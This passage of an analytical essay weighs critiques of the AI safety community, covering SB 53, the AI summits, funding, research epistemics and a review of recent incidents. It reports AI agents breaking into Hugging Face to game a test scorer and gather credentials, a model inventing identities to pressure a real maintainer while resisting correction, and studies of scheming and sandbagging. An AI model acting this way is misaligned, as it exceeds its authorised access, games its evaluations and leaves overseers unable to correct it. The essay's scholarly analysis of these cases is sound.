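California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fits the critique better. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses much the same figures as OpenAI's governance framework: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

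- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination cannot meet this definition, however many people it affects. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes would not meet it either, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

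California also regulates everyday harms, but outside its frontier safety law, SB 53, and mainly through duties on employers and operators. Two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state civil rights regulator's rules on automated hiring took effect that October. Europe's drafters defended the same division of labour, and California's version has the same weakness when the fault lies in the underlying model.

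### From Bletchley to Delhi

Critics cite the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 more often than any other event. Just before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent the prime minister an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They complained that the summit was closed, that it was concerned with remote dangers, and that it had sidelined the workers and communities whom AI affected most. In her speech in London, Kamala Harris made a similar point about what should count as a serious danger. Wang quotes her asking, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

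The summit's documents covered more than its reputation suggests. Fearnley and Habli note that the British government's discussion paper included bias, unfair representation and disruption to labour markets under "societal harms", one of its three headings. The declaration that governments signed also mentioned human rights. The philosopher John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, objected that it stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Campaigners made the opposite complaint about the summit. Both had a point, because a government can easily sign a broad declaration, while the guest list and main programme show its priorities.

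France held the next major summit in February 2025 and dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the AI Action Summit. The programme included work, culture and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same words the campaigners had used about Bletchley.

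By February 2026, when India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside inclusion, economic development and others. If the safety community controlled the summits' agenda in 2023, it had lost that control within 15 months. Everyday harms gained only some of the agenda space that safety lost. President Macron used the Paris meeting to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the governments that had lost interest in extinction risk often also wanted to avoid new rules on discrimination.

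### Attention and money

The distraction argument is the best-known form of the displacement claim. It assumes that attention is limited, that stories about extinction draw much of it away from harms people already suffer, and that officials and donors follow the attention. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that people in the ethics camp fear losing both money and researchers in this way, and that people on the safety side have sometimes denied that the imbalance exists.

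Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute partly to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think it will never happen will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted and ask what else it could have paid for, while those who think it likely will see both loss of control and everyday harms as underfunded problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns the public. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about various risks. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient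 result afterwards.

Their findings, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, go against the distraction argument. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence of how ordinary readers respond but weak evidence about institutions. Participants saw a few headlines, whereas the critics are concerned with years of coverage. Participants could also worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a minister who spends money on one danger can't spend the same money on another. The experiments also don't show what editors leave out when they run another story about extinction, because the researchers chose the headlines that every participant saw.

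Budgets would be better evidence. In Britain, the government's competition for ways of reducing bias in AI, which opened in October 2023, offered up to £400,000, while the Frontier AI Taskforce was promised £100 million, 250 times as much. The gap shows that ministers found frontier AI more exciting, but not that the taskforce took money from work on bias, because the data protection and equality regulators deal with discrimination from their own budgets, and nobody has shown that ministers would otherwise have spent the £100 million on fairness.

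Private giving grew on both sides. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including work on democracy, workers' rights and accountability. In October 2025, a similar group promised $500 million over five years. These sums are comparable to Coefficient Giving's $205 million or more for work on advanced AI since January 2024. The comparison is inexact because the foundations' promises also cover subjects such as education and the arts, but the totals make it hard to argue that donors abandoned everyday harms to focus on extinction risk.

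Companies have made cuts in both AI ethics and AI safety. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google says she resigned. This was almost two years before ChatGPT, when extinction had little place in corporate policy. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team it had created to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These cases suggest that companies lose patience with research from either field when it slows their products.

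Researchers' attention is still sharply divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety set combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with others from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two authors read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three risk categories.

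Discrimination, exclusion and toxic content dominated the ethics papers. The safety papers most often concerned badly specified systems, such as a model that fits its test data too closely and fails elsewhere. Safety researchers rarely studied how to understand or reduce bias, and they almost never involved affected people in designing a system, a common practice in ethics research. The two fields share other problems, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

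Some of this division comes from the method. The comparison defined its ethics set by two conferences where fairness papers tend to appear, so it would have put many of those papers in that set whatever their authors called them. A map of topics shows what people studied, but not whether safety research drew anyone away from studying bias. It also doesn't cover funding, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave as an open question.

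The trend over time fits the displacement claim less well. The safety and ethics papers have grown more alike in their language, and the safety papers have shifted more than the ethics papers. If concern about extinction were crowding out everyday harms among researchers, one would expect the opposite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that the papers may be converging because scientists who write with the help of AI are starting to sound the same.

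### When everyday harms add up

Most of this dispute assumes that everyday harms and existential risks are separate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon and co-author of both studies of the research literature, rejects that assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first released in 2024. In the familiar kind of existential risk, which she calls "decisive", a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions together cause it, though none would be catastrophic alone.

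The argument depends on how the disruptions interact. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, AI-generated falsehoods weaken people's trust in news and elections. Surveillance and rights violations weaken their trust in government, while automation and unstable markets make many of them poorer. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a divided public can't agree on economic reform and a distrusted government can't calm a panic. The weakened society then collapses after a shock that a healthy one would have recovered from, such as a large cyberattack on power grids.

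If she is right, a person who cares only about preventing extinction still has reason to care about disinformation and surveillance. The frameworks would also miss some of the risk, because developers test each model separately for the ability to cause a single disaster. A model and its competitors could all pass every test and still add to the strain.

The weak point is the claim that the damage accumulates, because societies also repair themselves. Courts strike down abusive programmes, voters remove governments and people learn to distrust fake videos. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires harms to outpace repairs for long enough that recovery becomes impossible. She gives a plausible account of how that could happen but no probability, and past societies have survived combinations of war, poverty and misrule without permanent collapse. The theory is also hard to use for setting priorities, since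 almost any harm could contribute to a general decline.

Scholars of AI ethics may have a different reservation, which is that if discrimination matters because it could help bring down civilisation, then discrimination that threatens only its victims matters less. Most of them would say that a wrongful arrest matters even if it does nothing to endanger civilisation. Kasirzadeh's argument is more useful for persuading the safety community, which can accept it without changing its view of what matters most. The community already has to some extent, since accumulative risks were among the most frequent specific concerns within one of the larger categories of safety research in the map of 3,550 papers.

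## Does a narrow origin make the categories less credible or less legitimate?

The discredit claim mixes two complaints, one about whether the safety community's fears are credible and one about whether it is legitimate for that community to choose for everyone. An argument that supports one complaint may not support the other. Suppose a mayor puts his brother-in-law in charge of a city's bridges, and the brother-in-law announces that one of them is about to collapse. Residents can object to the appointment, but they should still send an engineer to look at the bridge.

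### When a belief's origin counts against it

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its tail. Daydreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Similarly, worries about AI aren't false just because they spread among transhumanists on internet forums.

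Origins matter more when the main reason to believe something is that other people believe it. A debunking argument explains a belief by a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be in a 20-degree room, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. A successful debunking argument therefore removes one reason to believe a claim but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

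Critics can point to several possible processes of this kind: grants from donors who fear AI, friendships within a close-knit group, and careers that would lose their point if AI turned out to be harmless. They would still have to show that the community would have believed in the danger even if there were none. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached their conclusions long before anyone could observe a highly capable AI system, which supports the critics' case. But Yudkowsky first set out to build superhuman AI and then changed his mind, which is harder to fit with it. The same argument applies to investors and engineers who are confident that AI is safe. They make money from AI that customers consider safe, so their confidence may have just as little to do with the truth.

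Pointing to a claim's origins does more to discredit testimony than arguments or experiments. When safety leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, outsiders have to rely on their judgement, so anything that might distort it is relevant. But if researchers report that a model helped novices with a laboratory task, other people can repeat the experiment, and the first team's motives soon stop mattering. Whether a model has reached a company's threshold can mostly be tested in this way. How much weight extinction deserves beside other problems depends much more on judgement, so the community's origins matter more to that question.

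### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, argues that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, which researchers usually take for granted. Suppose that a model in an experiment overwrites the command that would shut it down. That looks like a drive for self-preservation to someone who assumes that models have stable goals. Someone who assumes that models follow whichever instruction is most prominent will blame muddled instructions, and the experiment alone can't show which of them is right. Because people seldom notice their own assumptions, Longino relies on critics to point them out. She sets four conditions for a community in which such criticism can work:

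1. Venues: there are recognised places where people can criticise one another's work.
2. Uptake: over time, members respond to criticism and change their beliefs.
3. Public standards: critics can find out how the community judges a claim, and can challenge those rules too.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: every perspective starts out as a possible contribution, though people can lose that standing if they refuse to engage with criticism.

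The safety community easily meets the first condition for its own members. Transformer credits LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum with detailed, fast and good-faith discussions that academic venues rarely offer. Outsiders have fewer places to join in. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for a peer-reviewed conference dedicated to AI safety to study and found that none existed. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported on why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

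The evidence is mixed on whether safety researchers learn from critics and from other fields. They have begun to use more control conditions and statistics, as critics asked. But specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the internal workings of models reinvent methods because they don't engage with the mainstream venues that published them.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten alignment papers for five good practices in supporting claims. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his test of openness about data and methods. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such checks could still be as high as 28%. Navaie scored all the papers himself. The pilot had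 no comparison group, and he considers independent replication uncommon in mainstream AI too, so it can't show that safety research is worse.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Among other things, researchers would register their hypotheses before an experiment, report failed results, and label speculation as speculation. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Claims would need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if they were wrong. Navaie worries mainly about false claims that a system is safe, while critics of the community worry more about false alarms. Replication by hostile outsiders would expose both.

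The community does worst on equality of authority. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Outsiders treated the community little better. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

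These results need a baseline, but nobody has scored AI ethics or ordinary machine learning against the same four conditions. Other sciences would fail some of them. Longino's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), describes research showing that scientists seldom try to replicate results, that contradicted findings stay in circulation, and that reviewers favour prestigious authors.

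Longino also points out that a community could meet the conditions internally and still go wrong. If all its members share an assumption, nobody inside will challenge it, and it may seem stronger than it is because it has survived so much criticism. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires a claim to survive criticism from every perspective inside the community, from broad justification, which also includes outside perspectives. Misuse uplift does fairly well by the broad standard, because biologists and arms-control specialists had worked out the reasoning for their own purposes. The claim that extinction from AI should outrank other problems has had less scrutiny from people who don't already share the community's outlook.

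No one has to give up a belief just because it fails the broad test. In Longino's view, researchers who learn that an assumption lacks firm support may keep it unless it conflicts with accepted data or with their other values and assumptions, but they must "withdraw excessive confidence". A forecaster who says 25% might respond by widening their range or moving towards AI researchers' median of 5%.

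In *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, Freedman (2009) objects that Longino's theory reduces objectivity to agreement by standards that depend on context. Freedman accepts that Longino gives a good reason to want varied investigators, but considers that reason political. If Freedman is right, the community's weak performance on equality counts more against its legitimacy than against the truth of its conclusions.

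### What fifty experts are worth

Shared assumptions also reduce the value of agreement, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out in the average. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same mistake and asking more people doesn't help. In general, the experts together carry the weight of

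*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how far an average tends to miss. If one expert's variance is *v*, the average of *n* correlated experts has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent experts has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the result.

If the errors of fifty experts correlate at 0.5, their combined judgment is about as informative as that of two independent experts (50/25.5). At a correlation of 0.1, it is about as informative as that of eight (50/5.9). Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety.

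Recruiting more of the same people hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the group from 50 to 100 raises its weight only from 1.96 to 1.98. If the 50 new experts instead come from another tradition, with the same correlation among themselves but errors unrelated to the first group's, the weight doubles to about 3.9. This is the best statistical case for consulting specialists in nuclear safety or the social study of science, which Schuett and colleagues recommended.

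The formula concerns correlated errors, and people can agree without making errors. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer because the evidence is overwhelming. Estimating *r* would require many questions with known answers, which forecasts of extinction don't provide. The formula also doesn't show the direction of a group's errors, so a community with strongly correlated errors could be underestimating the danger.

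Self-selection gives some reason to expect the community to overestimate AI risk. Imagine that 1,000 computer scientists each think about AI risk alone and reach widely varying conclusions, and that the 20 most worried then take jobs in AI safety. The new field would be almost unanimous even though its members had not influenced one another. Self-selection therefore weakens the charge of groupthink, because it explains much of the community's uniformity. But a survey of the 20 would mainly reflect who applied for the jobs. Self-selection has the opposite effect at companies that build AI, because people who think the work is reckless are less likely to apply.

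### Talking apes and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed comparison between research on covert "scheming" by AI models and the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison amounts to a specific charge of group bias. The paper came from the UK AI Security Institute, which works on the same risks.

The ape studies began with great success. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was also enthusiastic at first, but he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Funders abandoned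 the field after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in many scheming studies:

- Anecdotes: researchers highlight a few striking transcripts without showing how often the behaviour occurs.
- Missing controls: in one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities, but it might only show that models follow instructions.
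- Weak theory: researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down sounds sinister, but a model that wavers between two desserts after conflicting advice would be doing much the same thing.
- Exaggerated language: researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming" when simpler explanations remain open.

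A study of chess shows how much the method matters. Researchers reported that models often cheated against a strong chess program. That was a fair description of OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such a move could simply be a bad one.

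Summerfield and his co-authors suspect that confirmation bias contributes to such errors, since the researchers involved are so few and so worried. That would explain the errors, but so would haste and inexperience. A proper test would check whether the same researchers demand more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. The ape comparison also counts against the popular remedy of peer review. The Gardners worked within conventional academic science and published in the journal Science, but they still made the mistake. The correction came from someone inside the field who had hoped for the opposite result.

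Researchers in the field have accepted part of the criticism. One who worked on four of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need good control conditions. But he defended the use of single examples in "red-teaming", where testers deliberately look for failures, because one violation is enough to refute a company's claim that its model always follows certain rules. He also defended words such as "pretend", because a model can play a character that has beliefs and aims, and users mostly deal with that character.

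Summerfield and his co-authors answered several other objections in advance. They conceded that AI, unlike chimpanzees, is quickly becoming more capable, so researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. They rejected the argument that the stakes are so high that researchers should treat any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They also insisted that they were asking for better research because they took the danger seriously. Their criticism is a reason to retest claims about scheming, which belong to autonomy risk, but not a reason to doubt that a model could help someone make a weapon.

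### The case for a small, separate group

A group that keeps to itself can sometimes be more reliable than a well-connected one. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to show how this could happen. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows it yet. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better and updates their opinion as they see results from the colleagues they are in touch with. If everybody sees all the results, an unlucky early run can persuade them all to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some are likely to miss the misleading results and continue with the new treatment until its advantage shows.

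Zollman found that such sparsely connected groups reached the truth more often but took longer. His real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. Researchers gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, perhaps because the rival theory about stomach acid had spread so widely. They returned to the bacterial idea only when a new staining method made the bacteria visible.

The result is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the models with different settings and found that the benefit of less contact disappears in larger groups, or when one option is clearly better than the other. The paper calls reducing contact between researchers "a robustly poor recommendation". Research on human extinction from AI has few researchers and ambiguous evidence, like the cases where the benefit remains. But for most of its history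 the field had arguments to exchange and hardly any experimental results, so the models apply to it only loosely.

The analogy, if accepted, supports the community's early isolation from other academics, but not the close ties among its members. When most academics thought the subject was fringe, a separate group kept an unpopular hypothesis alive. Inside that group, however, a misleading result on a forum can reach nearly everyone within days, which is the situation Zollman warned about. Zollman (2012) later found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* that more contact between people who disagree can help them reach both agreement and truth, though not always. That fits the idea of several research groups working separately and then testing one another's conclusions.

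Other philosophers defend specialists in neglected problems without relying on isolation. Philip Kitcher argued that science does better when some people pursue unlikely ideas, because if everyone follows the most promising approach, nobody will find an answer that lies outside it. Miriam Solomon went further and argued that a scientific community can be rational even if its members are biased, as long as their biases point in different directions. On either view, it was good for science that a few hundred people took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously while nearly everyone else ignored it. But both arguments depend on other researchers pursuing other ideas, so they don't justify letting one group's priorities determine which tests an entire industry must run.

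### Who notices which harms

According to standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from Marxist ideas, a group's beliefs reflect its social position and interests. In a society with unequal power, the accepted theories tend to suit the powerful, and excluded people are more likely to come up with alternatives. People subject to an AI system may therefore notice harms that its designers miss. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, noticed as a graduate student at MIT that face-detection software did not find her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. A lighter-skinned engineer could have used the same software for years without discovering the problem.

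The theory explains omissions from the list of risks better than it explains mistakes in it. If few members of the safety community have been denied a benefit or a job by an algorithm, they may underrate those harms. Critics sometimes add that well-off technologists focus on extinction because it is one of the few dangers that would not spare them. That may explain why they noticed the danger, but it doesn't make the danger less real. The theory also doesn't imply that excluded people are right about everything, and nobody can speak about extinction from experience. It supports adding categories and asking more people what they have seen, but it gives no reason to remove a category such as biological weapons.

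### Who decides how much risk is too much

Even if a danger is real and the tests are good, someone has to decide when to act. Philosophers call the chance of drawing a false conclusion from good evidence "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should consider the consequences of a mistake when they decide how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 with a study of research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. She showed that the problem arises well before the final conclusion, for example when a scientist classifies a borderline tissue sample from a laboratory animal. Neither way of classifying doubtful samples is neutral, because regularly calling them cancerous makes false alarms more likely, while regularly calling them noncancerous makes it more likely that a poison stays on the market.

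Thresholds for AI models involve the same choice. A developer's users and shareholders lose something if it holds back a harmless model, but strangers may die if it releases a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, and suppose a wrong release is *L* times as bad as a wrong delay. Delay is the better choice when *p* × *L* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

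Two people can agree on every scientific question and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose both put the probability that it is dangerous, *p*, at 2%, but they disagree about *L*, how many times worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. One sets *L* at 9, so she would hold the model back only if *p* were above 10%, and she releases it. The other sets *L* at 999, so his limit is 0.1%, and he holds it back. Laboratory tests can't determine what *L* should be. A biologist may know more than anyone else about *p*, but that gives her no special right to choose *L* for everybody.

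Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others. The safety community could likewise publish its estimates and let governments set the limits. Douglas's dioxin study shows why it is hard to separate reporting from deciding, since judgements about which error is worse have already affected the evidence. An evaluator who decides how much help to give a model during a test, or how to score a half-correct answer, faces the same problem as a scientist classifying a borderline sample.

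Douglas tries to limit the influence of values by distinguishing two roles for them. They may affect how much evidence a scientist requires, but they must not serve as reasons for believing a claim. In the dispute over scheming, her rule means Summerfield and his co-authors are right that high stakes can't turn a weak anecdote into strong evidence. But a government could agree that the evidence is weak and still take precautions, because it fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. Critics doubt that anyone can keep the two roles apart in practice.

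Torsten Wilholt connects legitimacy with credibility. He argues that people who rely on someone else's research trust the researcher to be honest and competent, and also to weigh possible errors roughly as they would. If safety researchers feared a missed catastrophe far more than the public does, and company researchers feared a delayed product more than the public does, outsiders would have a reason to discount both groups' verdicts, even if neither group ever made a factual mistake. Critics can therefore fairly question the moral outlook of the people who design the tests without committing the genetic fallacy.

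A more representative group of experts would not fully solve this, since philosophers and scientists disagree about values as much as other people do. In her work on pollution, Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that members of the public should help set reasonable limits for exposure to radioactive material, because the choice of a limit is partly ethical. Residents can have a say in how much radiation they will accept without knowing how to measure it. Applied to AI, this approach would leave testing to specialists and let other people help decide what to test for and which results should stop a release.

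### What each conclusion would justify

Critics who establish a narrow origin often go straight to a remedy that needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The danger doesn't exist or is negligible | Dropping the category |
| Mainly people with shared assumptions have checked the danger | Retesting it with independent researchers |
| The danger is real, but the community overrates it compared with others | Reweighting: moving money, staff or attention |
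| The list is sound but covers only part of what "safety" means | Renaming it, for instance as a list of catastrophic risks |
| People who bear the consequences had no say in weighing the errors | Sharing the decision |

A narrow origin can be reason enough to retest a category, since it reduces the weight of the community's agreement, but dropping the category requires evidence about the danger. The Trump administration's campaign skips that requirement when it treats the funding of AI safety as a reason to dismiss fears of an AI takeover. The ideological critique can make the same mistake if it concludes from an idea's eugenic roots that the danger is imaginary.

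Proof that the community exaggerates extinction risk would not be enough to justify reweighting the dangers, because that requires comparing them. A donor that cut its estimate of extinction risk from 25% to 5% might still make extinction its highest priority, depending on what else the money could do and how much weight the donor gives to future people.

Renaming is easier and would remove some confusion, but critics may find that it changes little else. A company could call its framework a catastrophic-risk policy and continue to release biased models under the same rules.

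Sharing the decision is the most demanding remedy and the only one that directly answers the complaint about legitimacy. It doesn't depend on showing that the community got anything wrong. A public body with real authority over release decisions might keep every current risk category and add discrimination as another. It might also decide that people would rather have new models sooner and accept more risk. Many critics who want wider participation would dislike that as much as the safety community would.

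## Have events borne out the community's choice of risks?

When AI companies wrote thresholds for autonomy, cyberattack and biological weapons in 2023 and 2024 but none for sexual deepfakes, they were in effect predicting which dangers would matter most. Events since then allow a rough check of that prediction. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, observes that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios that effective altruist blogs described years ago. This is weak evidence, because people who describe enough disasters will eventually describe one that resembles a real event, and the editorial doesn't count the scenarios that never came true.

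A stricter way to judge each category of risk is to look for three steps. First, models gain the relevant ability. Second, someone uses it against real targets, or a model does so by itself. Such use can still fall short of the third step, which is harm on the scale the companies had in mind. For Anthropic in 2023, that meant, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

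### Autonomy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, often over many steps. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact anyway, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

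The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The only customer content reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face investigated with outside forensic specialists and told the police, while OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible.

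The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test set by OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Agents found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

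This was reward hacking, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Bostrom's argument about gathering resources also has some support, since OpenAI reports that some agents put aside their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. However, all three companies had first chosen self-replication as their warning sign, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators stressed it in their findings. The companies had chosen the right broad category of risk but had watched for a different version of it.

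Other developers then disclosed breaches by their models. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) adds one company hacked by a Meta model and three hacked by Google's Gemini. These seven breaches are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and the group went ahead. Anthropic had told its models to break into another machine in a fictional scenario, so they did roughly what it had asked, but to the wrong target. The same contractor, a start-up called Irregular, ran the tests for all three developers, so the seven breaches are not independent evidence.

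A test by the UK AI Security Institute is more troubling, although the target was a single person. In the summer of 2026, the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic, which disclosed the episode in October, said the model was "very difficult to shift" from the plan even after being told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This failed correction is closer to the community's central worry than a model mistaking a real network for a simulated one.

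Critics of the industry blame poor security for much of this. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

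Both explanations can be true. Failing to contain a dangerous model is negligent, but the failure matters because the model is dangerous. The security explanation supports the view of Lazar and his co-authors that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. It also suggests testing dangerous models on machines that cannot reach anyone else's, a more modest remedy than solving alignment.

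### Misuse uplift

The 2018 report on malicious use predicted automated hacking within about five years. A case came to light somewhat later than that, in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

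The campaign passes the second step for cyberattack, but it is an imperfect example of uplift. State hackers could already break into companies, so they gained mostly speed and scale, while the AI companies' early thresholds also covered amateurs gaining a new ability. The evidence also rests largely on Anthropic's word, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

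Tests by the UK institute leave less doubt about the ability itself. The institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

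The safeguards that companies built against misuse can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In 2023, Dario Amodei warned the Senate that within two or three years AI might give people the ability to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period has passed, and there is no publicly known case of such an attack carried out with AI's help. This doesn't refute him, since people might have the ability without using it, and few want to commit mass murder. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested the ability more directly.

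The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over several weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together simulated the practical work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. This difference is well within the range of chance.

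Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have nearly tripled a novice's chances or cut them by more than three quarters. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate included no benefit.

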